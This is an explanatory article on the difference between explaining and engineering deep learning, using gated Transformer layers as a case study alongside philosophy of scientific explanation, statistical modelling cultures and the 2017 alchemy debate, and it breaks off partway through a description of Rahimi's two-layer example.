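# Explanation and engineering as aims of deep learning research

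## What is the difference between explaining deep learning and engineering it?

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, is the basis of chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. The people who build these networks can write down every step of the calculation but often cannot say why one design learns better than another, or why a network that fits its training examples also does well on new ones. Explaining deep learning means answering such questions, while engineering it means making networks work better, whether or not anyone knows why. Researchers disagree about how much each kind of work needs the other and which deserves more of the field's effort.

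A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a neuron multiplies the inputs 2, −1 and 3 by the weights −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The products add up to −2.0, which an S-shaped activation function turns into about 0.12. Neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next, and a network is deep if it has more than one layer between input and output. The network's parameters are its weights and some constants that neurons add to their sums. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

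The parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them using a collection of examples called the training data. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step, the computer works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The learning rate and the width of a layer are both hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training.

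A network could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so researchers also measure its loss on test data held back from training. Performance on data outside the training set is called generalisation, and the difference between test loss and training loss is the generalisation gap. A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, on which different people's models can compete. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a model's accuracy changes even between similar datasets, but the ranking of image classifiers stayed surprisingly stable. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes.

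### The two aims

Research with an engineering aim tries to produce methods or systems that perform better on some task. It succeeds when a method scores higher, or reaches the same score with fewer resources, even if the inventor doesn't know why it works. The test is usually a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which the case for a new algorithm rests largely on beating the best existing result.

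The aim of explanatory research is to find out why networks train, generalise or behave as they do. It starts from a phenomenon, a repeatable observation that calls for an explanation. It succeeds when someone finds an explanation that holds up in cases it was not built to fit, even if no score improves. Philosophers disagree about what else an explanation needs.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make a similar distinction. They tell newcomers that benchmarks measure progress in applied deep learning, while a scientist of deep learning should be judged by what the work adds to collective understanding. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, separates epistemic rigor, the standards for establishing knowledge, from operational rigor, which concerns reliable performance in use. Nguyen holds that operational rigor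 has dominated modern deep learning. Epistemic rigor requires reproducible findings, predictions made before the experiment, and explanations.

### One component, studied twice

The difference is easiest to see where two groups have studied the same part of the same kind of network. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, contains feed-forward layers. In the older version, each of these layers multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, added a gate. The gated layer multiplies its input by two matrices separately, applies an activation function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together, number by number, before applying the final matrix. Because this layer has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut its width by a third,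 from 3,072 units to 2,048, to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same.

The ungated baseline reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 and the gated version, SwiGLU, reached 1.636, where a lower value means the model predicts held-out text better. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 72.76 to 74.56. Chance is an unlikely cause, since in shorter runs the gap between the two designs was several times larger than the variation between repeats. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), a gated variant also lowered the final loss of a model with 223 million parameters from 1.865 to 1.807. This is a clear engineering success, but Shazeer offered no explanation for it and credited "divine benevolence".

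In Shazeer's results, changing the activation function without adding a gate brought no gain. A gate with no activation function, just two matrices and a multiplication, reached 1.648, about 70% of the improvement. The multiplication therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the activation function, but investigating whether and why this is so is a different job from reporting the score.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) addressed this question six years later in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. A lower test loss can come from a better fit to the training data or from a smaller generalisation gap, so they trained networks with and without gates and measured the two separately. At any given training loss, the gap was nearly the same with and without the gate, both in image models and in GPT-2, a small language model. The difference was not statistically significant. That result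 alone would be weak evidence, because a crude measurement could miss a real difference. But the same plots showed a clear shift when they changed the optimiser, the rule for updating parameters, so the measurement could detect an effect of that size. They concluded that the gate helps mainly by making training faster.

They also offer an explanation for why training speeds up. When gradient descent adjusts a network to fit one example, its outputs on other examples change too. A table called the neural tangent kernel records how strongly each pair of examples is coupled. The number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the table's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Lyu and colleagues showed that adding a gate multiplies each entry by the similarity of the two inputs. This shrinks the entries for unlike examples, so the examples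 interfere less with one another. With n examples of d numbers each, the condition number falls from the order of n/d to the order of n/d². The explanation also implies that the ungated network is ahead early in training and the gated one overtakes it later, and small experiments on random data and handwritten digits showed this pattern.

The proof covers very wide two-layer networks with random inputs. The features in these networks hardly change during training, and Simon and colleagues doubt that this setting is the right one to study, because real networks do learn features. The condition number also fell in GPT-2 and in an image Transformer, which supports the account but doesn't show that it is the full explanation at scale.

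*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) gives a second explanation. A plain neuron contributes a straight line to the network's output, while a gated one contributes a parabola, and curves fit smooth targets better than straight segments do. For functions of one variable, Queiruga derived that the error falls as 1/P² for plain networks with P parameters and as 1/P³ for gated ones, and measured exponents of 2.18 and 3.12. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the error to about a quarter for plain networks and an eighth for gated ones. On a dataset of California house prices, both had an exponent of 0.09, so gating gave no advantage.

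Queiruga's account concerns how well a network of a given size can fit its target, and Lyu's concerns how quickly training reaches that fit. Both may be true, and either would lower the training loss, so measurements of the generalisation gap cannot decide between them. The gate has nevertheless long been standard. The major language model families PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted SwiGLU, and in August 2026 *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* was still testing whether one feature of its curve is needed.

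### Four products of research

Most papers in the field contribute a method, an empirical law, an account of a mechanism, a theorem, or some combination of these. A method is a procedure or design that others can use, like Shazeer's gate. Methods usually serve the engineering aim, but they often create work for the explanatory one, because a method that works for no known reason needs explaining.

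An empirical law is a measured regularity that predicts results without explaining why it holds. Scaling laws are the best-known case in deep learning. Within a family of networks, the loss falls predictably, following a power law, as network size, data and training compute grow. Engineers use these laws to decide how to divide a computing budget. For researchers who want to explain deep learning, the laws are a starting point. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people found by measurement and understood later, and note that no theory can yet reliably predict the scaling exponents for realistic networks.

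An account of a mechanism describes what inside the network or its training produces the phenomenon. Lyu's story about interference between examples is such an account, and so are the findings of mechanistic interpretability, which identifies the internal mechanisms behind trained networks' behaviour. Such accounts usually serve the explanatory aim.

Theorems mostly serve to explain deep learning, but a proof explains a real network only to the extent that its assumptions fit that network. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* includes, among its partial explanations, bounds that help explain why networks often generalise better with more data. These bounds are loose, meaning that real networks do much better than the bounds guarantee. Theorems can also guide engineering. Proofs that gradient-based training converges in simple settings gave people a reason to try it in harder ones.

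A single paper can serve both aims, because the controlled comparison that shows a method works often provides most of the evidence needed to explain why. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to another part of the Transformer, the attention layer, which mixes information between words. They compared more than 30 variants, and the best lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Using the same number of extra parameters to add attention heads, the layer's parallel units, lowered it only to 5.953, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain.

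Qiu and colleagues then examined how the gate works. An ordinary gate multiplies each number by a value between 0 and 1, and in the trained models most of these multipliers were near 0, so the gate blocked most of its input. Qiu and colleagues built a version whose multipliers could not go below 0.5. It kept the gate's nonlinearity (without which two successive matrices are equivalent to one) but could no longer block anything, and perplexity rose to 5.900. So the blocking accounts for about half of the gain. The paper presents a method and describes a mechanism behind it, but it proves no theorem, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theoretical explanation for why the gated models also handled long texts better.

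### Questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Research can explain deep learning through experiment and engineer it through mathematics. Qiu's account of the attention gate came from experiments alone, while Queiruga used the mathematics of curve fitting to design a new unit with an extra multiplication. In a one-variable test, the new unit's error fell faster still, with an exponent of about 3.5.

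Explaining deep learning is also different from explaining a single output to a user. Someone whose loan application a network has rejected wants to know which facts about the application decided the outcome. Knowing why gated networks train faster wouldn't help them, and a good answer to their question may reveal nothing about why such networks learn at all.

Scientists in other fields also use networks as tools, and there "explanation" can mean explaining the thing the network makes predictions about. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* counts as the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research. Whether such a network explains anything about proteins is a question about biology. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats prediction as necessary but not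 sufficient for deep scientific understanding, and grants that a network may be useful even when nobody can explain how it reaches its predictions. Explaining why the network learned to predict so well is part of explaining deep learning.

### What is in dispute

The most practical disagreement is over whether one more researcher, or one more month of computing time, would do more good in explanatory work or in engineering. A person can value explanation highly and still think that enough people are working on it.

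Researchers also disagree about whether explanation has value apart from its uses. Simon and colleagues think it does. They suggest that the principles behind learning in networks might shed light on biological intelligence, and they advise researchers to set benchmarks aside when a scientific result brings no gain in performance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that practical utility drives the field and that researchers should ask what useful knowledge an explanation will yield. The two views differ on the value of explaining a phenomenon that appears in small laboratory networks but never in practice.

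The question of whether engineering needs explanation at all drew wide attention in 2017, when a conference speech compared machine learning to alchemy. The gate in the feed-forward layer suggests that engineering can proceed without explanation for a long time. The attention gate suggests the opposite. An earlier method, Switch Heads, used a gate to choose among several alternative sub-networks, or experts, inside the attention layer. When Qiu and colleagues cut the number of experts to one, so that the gate had nothing left to choose, much of the improvement remained. Engineers who credited the improvement to the choice of experts would have put their effort into the wrong part. But an ablation corrected the mistake, and running it required no theory of deep learning.

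## What do philosophers mean by explanation, prediction and understanding?

Whether an ablation explains anything, or only shows which part of a method matters, depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have given several answers since the 1940s, and statisticians have debated a related question, whether good predictions need a true model. The philosophers' answers are easier to compare when applied to one example: why does a network with a gate in its feed-forward layers train faster than one without? According to Lyu and colleagues, the gate reduces interference between dissimilar training examples, which lowers the condition number of the neural tangent kernel and so reduces the number of training steps.

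### Explanation as derivation from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises state general laws and the particular conditions that held at the time, and its conclusion describes what happened. One example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and the column climbs, because mercury expands much more than glass. The drop and the rise both follow logically from the laws of thermal expansion and a few facts about the thermometer.

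Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The conclusion must follow from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and the premises must be true. They rejected the weaker requirement that the premises only be strongly supported by evidence, because a correct explanation could then stop being correct when new evidence came in.

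None of these conditions depends on whether the event has already happened. The same argument is an explanation if someone gives it afterwards and a prediction if someone gives it beforehand, so for Hempel and Oppenheim explanation and prediction have the same logical form. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict the event. By that standard, saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed is an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Philosophers call this account the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful".

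The answer about the gate fits the model well. The law is that training time grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, and the conditions are the presence of the gate and the number and size of the examples. Together they imply the shorter training time. Hempel and Oppenheim also allowed for explaining a law by deriving it from a more general one, as Newton's laws yield Galileo's law of falling bodies. A theory that derived the scaling laws of deep learning from more general laws would explain them in this sense.

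But Hempel's model may count too many things as explanations. If a scaling law is a law, then under the model, calculating a network's loss from its size and training data explains that loss, even though the formula gives no reason why larger networks do better. It is hard to settle whether a scaling law qualifies. Hempel contrasted a real law, that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, with an accidental truth, that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. He never found a satisfactory rule for telling the two kinds apart, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, no later proposal has won general acceptance.

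The best-known objections concern the direction of explanation. Salmon's survey *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* describes Sylvain Bromberger's example of a flagpole. A pole of height h, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. We can also use the equation to derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. This derivation meets all four conditions, but hardly anyone thinks that the shadow explains the pole's height.

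In a second case, a sharp drop in a barometer's reading reliably comes before a storm because changes in the atmosphere cause both. If that regularity is a law, the law and the reading together imply that a storm will come, so the reading should explain the storm even though it doesn't cause it. Salmon argued that an explanation has to cite causes, which a valid derivation can fail to do.

Deep learning has cases like the flagpole and the barometer. Someone can calculate the condition number from the number of training steps, but the training time didn't cause the condition number to have that value. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, by Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar, gives a deliberately silly example of a barometer. They rounded the parameters of some networks and counted the prime numbers among them. The count closely tracked test performance,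 even where that performance rose and fell in surprising ways, but nobody would expect to improve a network by giving it more prime numbers.

### Explanation as what would change

The philosopher James Woodward deals with these cases by asking what would happen if someone intervened. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his *Making Things Happen* (2003) makes the possibility of intervention and manipulation essential to both causation and explanation. An intervention changes one thing from outside, without affecting the outcome by any other route. Lengthening the pole makes the shadow grow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground doesn't change the pole. Similarly, pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm.

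On this account, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It doesn't need a law without exceptions. Woodward (1997) used the weaker idea of an invariant relationship, which stays the same while various other things change. This idea suits research on neural networks, where a relationship may hold for very wide networks but fail for narrow ones.

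On Woodward's account, the explanation of the gate implies two claims that an experiment could test. Lowering the condition number without a gate should also speed up training, and a gate that doesn't change the condition number should not. Lyu and colleagues' measurements in GPT-2 don't settle either claim, because the gate might separately speed up training and lower the condition number, just as the atmosphere separately affects the barometer and the storm. Their proof rules this out only for the very wide networks it covers.

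Qiu and colleagues came closer to meeting the standard when they built a version of their attention gate that could not block its input, because this intervened on the supposed cause itself. An ordinary ablation is also an intervention. It explains a little, because it answers one question of the kind Woodward asks for, which is how well the method would have done without the part. But it doesn't show how the part produces its effect.

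### Unification and intelligibility

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher proposed that science explains by deriving many facts from few patterns of argument. On this view, Newton's mechanics explains so much because the same laws cover planets and falling stones. Kitcher answers the flagpole problem without mentioning causes. People normally explain a thing's size by describing how it originated and what has happened to it since, and this pattern works for poles, mountains and living things. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and using it in place of the first would lose many, because plenty of objects cast no usable shadow.

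The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Eric Barnes's objection to the view that explanation is unification. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so an astronomer can derive the planets' present positions from their future ones with the same laws and number of patterns as the other way around. Yet most people think the past explains the future, not the reverse. Unification therefore seems to be a common feature of good explanations, but it can't by itself account for the direction of explanation in the flagpole case.

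By this measure, the account of the gate is stronger because the same derivation also yields other results, such as the early lead of the ungated network. Queiruga's account uses a different pattern of argument, which relies on curve fitting. A theory that derived both would unify more. How far researchers should hold out for such broad theories, instead of explaining one observation at a time, is a separate dispute.

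Henk de Regt shifted attention from the explanation to the person who has it. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* reports his view, from *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with an intelligible theory and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. A theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without doing an exact calculation, so an expert may find a theory intelligible when a beginner does not. This requires a skill and has little to do with the pleasant feeling of having got the point, which Beisbart notes has often accompanied bad explanations.

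The account of the gate does well by this standard. If the gate helps by weakening the links between unlike examples, it should help less when all the examples resemble one another. Someone who understands the account can make this prediction without computing a condition number, and can then test it. Someone who could only run a program that printed the expected training time might predict just as accurately but would understand much less.

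### Why a false model can predict better than a true one

Statisticians came to the question of explanation and prediction through their work with data. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman pictured nature as a box that takes in variables x and puts out a response y. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture assume that the box has a particular form, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, then estimate the weights and draw conclusions about nature from them. People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function that predicts y well and judge it by its accuracy on new data. Neural networks and the practice of comparing methods by benchmark both belong to this second culture.

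Breiman thought that nearly all statisticians belonged to the first culture and that this had harmed the field. Conclusions drawn from a model are about the model, and they may be wrong if the model is a poor copy of nature. Often several models fit the data about equally well but imply that different variables matter. Breiman still wanted to learn about nature, but he held that a model has to predict accurately before anyone should trust what it seems to reveal.

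Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) argues that explanation and prediction call for different choices at almost every stage of modelling, from collecting data to choosing variables and judging the result. Explanatory modelling uses data to test a causal theory, while predictive modelling aims to forecast new cases accurately. Shmueli points out that the model closest to the truth may not give the best forecasts, as the standard decomposition of prediction error into bias, variance and noise shows.

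Suppose that y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A researcher estimates f from a sample and gets a function f̂, which would have come out differently with a different sample. The expected squared error in predicting a new case is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x)).

The first term is the noise, which no model can remove. The second is the squared bias, which measures how far the average estimate, over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, is from the truth. The third is the variance, which measures how much the estimates vary between samples. A researcher who wants to explain y needs a small bias, because bias means the function is wrong. A researcher who only wants to predict y wants the total to be small, and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance.

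A small example shows how this can favour a false model. Let y = az + bx + ε, where z and x both have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Both really affect y. If the researcher keeps x in the model, the sample has to supply an estimate of b, and with n observations the variance of that estimate is about σ²/(n·Var(x)). Each prediction multiplies the error in b by x, which adds σ²/n to the expected squared error. If the researcher leaves x out, there is no b to estimate, but every prediction misses the amount bx, which adds b²Var(x). The errors in estimating a are nearly the same either way. So leaving out x improves the predictions when

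b²Var(x) < σ²/n.

Suppose b = 1, Var(x) = 1 and σ = 10. With 50 observations, keeping x adds 100/50 = 2 to the expected squared prediction error and leaving it out adds 1, so the false model predicts better. With 400 observations, keeping x adds only 0.25, so the true model predicts better. The two are level at n = 100. With 50 observations, the estimate of b is typically off by about 1.4, while leaving out x in effect sets b to zero, which is off by exactly 1. With 400 observations, the estimate is typically off by only 0.5. Noise adds 100 to the error in every case, so the better choice reduces the total by only about one per cent, but the reductions add up when there are dozens of weak predictors.

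At n = 50, the model without x gives better forecasts but a worse explanation, because it implies that changing x would not affect y. In fact, raising x by one unit would raise y by one unit on average. Hempel and Oppenheim may have been right that a complete and true explanation would also predict. But researchers have to estimate their models from limited data, and leaving out part of the true explanation can then improve the forecasts.

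The algebra also holds for neural networks, but it doesn't determine how bias and variance change as a network grows. Statisticians long expected the total error to fall and then rise with size, but in some experiments the error of very large networks falls a second time. It is still true for neural networks that a higher benchmark score doesn't show that a method's inventor was right about why it works, and that an explanation can be correct even if using it improves no score.

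### Does the complete arithmetic explain a network?

Researchers can have all the facts about a neural network, which they can't have about the weather. Given the parameters and an input, a computer can list every multiplication that leads to the output. Given the training data and the parameters' starting values, it can also list every change to every parameter during training. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this record accounts exactly for anything a network does. They also think it is plainly a poor explanation because it lacks utility: nobody can learn general principles from it or use it to build something better.

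Usefulness may not be all that matters. Hempel's model gives little basis for faulting the record, since the output follows from true premises. The strongest objection it supports is that the record contains definitions and arithmetic where the model requires a law of nature. Woodward's account has a similar difficulty. Franklin-Hall (2016) argued in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that early versions of the account give no reason to rank a scientist's high-level explanation above a fine-grained physical one. A network's arithmetic illustrates the problem, because anyone with the code can change a weight and recompute the result to answer any question about what would have happened otherwise.

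The objections to Hempel give a better account of why the record of a training run doesn't explain its result. Table salt that a witch has touched with a wand always dissolves in water, but the wand has nothing to do with it. Salmon remarked that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", and the record of a training run contains many of them. If someone trains the same design again from a different random start, nearly every number in the record changes, but the final loss hardly does. The record includes the details that mattered, but it doesn't show which ones they are.

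The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about gases. Even if a physicist could trace the path of every molecule in an expanding gas, the account would leave out that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. Temperature, pressure and volume capture that fact because they describe what all those paths have in common. The condition number has this role in the account of the gate, because two networks with entirely different weights can have the same condition number.

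*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that a person can understand a system only through a compact description of it. Its simplest example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, though a player can learn never to lose by following three rules. Nobody has found comparable rules for the board game Go, which has roughly 10^1600 reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 choices at each. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out much that would improve play, so a network that plays well may contain knowledge that no short list can hold.

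Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the same is true of networks that recognise images. By 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions. They think this reflects the world the networks learn from, which is full of unconnected facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no formula generates such knowledge. The code that trains a network, by contrast, can be shorter than 100 lines. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn, through their design, loss function and learning rule, and suggest that neuroscientists study brains in the same way.

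The argument doesn't show that trained networks are beyond understanding. Lillicrap and Kording admit that someone may yet find a language that describes them compactly. Even if no short description covers everything a network has learned, one may still cover a particular thing it does. Qiu and colleagues gave a short, informative description of what their gate blocks, although the models around it had billions of parameters.

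The code for training a deep network is short, and anyone with some experience can read it, but researchers still disagree about why the resulting networks generalise so well. So even if understanding requires a short description, this one is not enough. By de Regt's standard, the code is intelligible as a recipe but much less so as a theory, because its results are hard to predict without running it.

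### Can an opaque network help people understand the world?

Scientists increasingly try to understand things such as diseases and the weather by using networks whose workings they don't understand. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a bigger obstacle than the network's opacity is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

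Sullivan begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This showed how mild individual preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had done so anywhere. Later surveys of where people want to live supplied some of the missing evidence. Knowing more about the software that runs the model would not have helped. Similarly, a climate scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing which of several methods it uses.

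Three networks then serve as a comparison:

- Deep Patient, which researchers trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts a wide range of diseases. Medical knowledge backs up some of what it picks out, but it may also rely on stand-ins, such as a doctor's earlier decision to order a test.
- A network that detects skin cancer from photographs has a much firmer link to its subject, because dermatologists already know that the look of a mole is evidence of cancer.
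- A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs has a very weak one. Its makers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and other evidence counts against the theory.

All three are about equally opaque, Sullivan argues, yet they give very different amounts of understanding. The difference must therefore come from the link.

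The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because the three cases are equally opaque and so can't show what a more transparent network would have added. Räz and Beisbart replied to Sullivan in 2022. Their main objection, which Beisbart has since restated, is that understanding why something happened requires knowing how it actually came about, and Sullivan's examples don't provide that knowledge. For example, Deep Patient may predict that someone will develop a disease without giving a doctor any idea why.

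The comparison with factorials also has a weakness. Hiding the method does no harm there because everyone knows which function the program computes, but nobody can write down the function that a network for reading handwritten digits is meant to compute. Even if every pixel were either black or white, a 28 by 28 grid would allow 2^784 images, or about 10^236. People can check the network on some of them and hope that the rest are similar. Sometimes they are not, as with a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Finding such a fault means learning about the network and its link to the world at the same time, so the two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate.

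In the later paper, Beisbart says that to understand an event a network has predicted, a scientist must have a correct explanation of it, accept that explanation for good reasons, and be able to reason with it. Suppose a network forecasts a thunderstorm. Its forecast amounts to an argument: today's measurements have certain values, the atmosphere behaves as the network's function describes, and so there will be a storm. The second premise is not a known law, and it doesn't describe a cause or mechanism. The function may contain a law, but the scientist can't tell without studying the network. A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers put the equations of fluid flow into it, even if its calculations are too long for anyone to follow.

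One apparent counterexample is a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets, but its designers had built Newton's second and third laws into it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Beisbart accepts, though, that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times with different inputs. In one study, a machine learning model reproduced the recent warming of the Earth only when the researchers included human influences on the climate. This suggests that those influences are a cause of the warming, provided that the model captures the real relationship and no other cause changed along with them.

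This dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. Opaque networks clearly contribute to understanding if it includes finding patterns that deserve further study, but if it requires knowing why a particular thing happened, Beisbart's objection holds for most networks in use. Sullivan has also qualified the original claim, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that the more harm a mistake could do, the more transparent the model's inner workings must be. Jensen (2026) continues the debate in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treating the networks as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without describing what produces it.

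### When the network is the thing to explain

Sullivan's main claim is about using a network to understand the world, so it does little to help researchers who want to explain deep learning itself. Sullivan grants that a network's opacity can prevent people from understanding the network. How much detail researchers need still depends on the question. They don't need the value of every weight to explain why gated networks train faster, just as they don't need to know where each coin moved to explain segregation. They may need much more detail to explain why one particular network mistook a dog for a wolf.

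Link uncertainty, by contrast, applies directly. Theorists often study simplified networks because they can prove things about them, and they then need evidence that real networks behave the same way. Simon and colleagues question this link when they doubt that very wide networks are the right ones to study. The proof about the gate shows only how a gate could speed up training in a model like GPT-2. The measurements in GPT-2 strengthen the link between the proof and the real model, and an experiment that changed the condition number without adding a gate would strengthen it further.

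Such experiments are much easier on networks than on storms or cities. A researcher can change one part, keep the data and the random starting values the same, and train again. The main limit is cost. Few people can afford to retrain a very large model for every question about what would have happened otherwise, so most researchers experiment on small models and then need evidence that large ones work the same way.

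## What was the 2017 dispute over machine learning as alchemy about?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told one of the main machine learning conferences that the field had become a form of alchemy. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. They disagreed about how much it matters that researchers can build networks that work without being able to explain why. Others had criticised the field's experiments decades earlier, and their complaints help show what Rahimi was asking for.

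### Earlier calls for a different kind of experiment

In *Machine learning as an experimental science*, Langley (1988) argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for mathematical analysis, so researchers would have to learn about them by experiment. Researchers could control nearly everything about an algorithm and its data, which Langley thought made the field more like physics than astronomy. An experiment required changing one thing, holding the rest constant, and comparing the results, so a single training run did not count. Langley called the removal of one component a "lesion", after the practice of cutting out part of an animal's brain to find out what that part does. Researchers now call it an ablation.

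A score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. An accuracy of 91% is unimpressive if 90% of the examples belong to one class, since always guessing that class does almost as well, while an accuracy of 69% is good if 30% of the labels are wrong. Langley wanted researchers to use artificial datasets as well as real ones, because real datasets differ in many ways at once, whereas a researcher can add a known amount of noise to an artificial one. The aim was to find out why a method succeeds or fails.

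Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, made a sharper complaint about research on search algorithms, which look for solutions to problems such as scheduling. Most studies resembled "track meets", in which an inventor compared a new algorithm with older ones on standard problems, published if it won, and wrote it off if it lost. This competitive testing, as Hooker called it, shows which algorithm is faster but not why, because each algorithm combines all of its inventor's best ideas and the contest doesn't test them separately. Hooker proposed scientific testing instead, which starts with a possible reason for good performance and checks it with a controlled experiment.

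Hooker's example is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every formula in a list true. A common algorithm picks a variable, sets it to true, simplifies the formulas, and picks another variable. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries false. The rule for picking the next variable seems to matter a lot, and Hooker and a co-author tested two explanations of why some rules work better than others. Good rules might leave a problem that is more likely to have a solution, or they might leave a simpler problem. Hooker and the co-author modeled both ideas mathematically to predict which rules should do well. Experiments refuted the predictions of the first idea and agreed with those of the second.

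Their programs were slower than the best published ones because they had left out other time-saving devices to isolate the effect of the rule. Hooker noted that the study contributed nothing by the usual standards, but thought these standards confused research with development. In Hooker's view, benchmarks are suitable for judging a finished product, but a researcher should be free to publish a slow algorithm, or even a complete failure, if it teaches people something.

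Hooker also described how benchmarks and algorithms come to suit each other. New test problems usually appear in a paper about an algorithm that solves most of them. Later algorithms with different strengths do badly on those problems, so their inventors are less likely to publish.

### The speech

Rahimi was accepting the conference's Test of Time award, which NeurIPS lists as honouring a 2007 paper by Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. In the speech, which the two had prepared together, Rahimi argued that methods can work while the theories behind them are false. As Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) recounts, Rahimi granted that alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to dismantle 2,000 years of alchemical theory before they could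 do better. Machine learning had successes too, such as programs that recognised speech and beat people at Go.

Rahimi gave two reasons to worry about this. The first was that machine learning systems had begun to affect health care, public debate and elections, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy". The second was that researchers ran many experiments to get a better score and few to explain puzzling observations, a complaint Hooker had already made about a much smaller field.

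### A network that stops improving

Rahimi illustrated the problem with a small network on which gradient descent does badly. The network has two layers and no activation function. It multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W₂ and then multiplies the result by a second matrix W₁. The right answer for each input is Ax, where A is a fixed matrix, and there is no noise. Training tries to minimise the average of

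‖W₁W₂x − Ax‖².

The loss can reach zero because the product of the two weight matrices only has to equal A. *The failure of gradient descent*, a programmer's re-run of the demonstration, uses 600 random data points, each with 13 input numbers and 4 output numbers.

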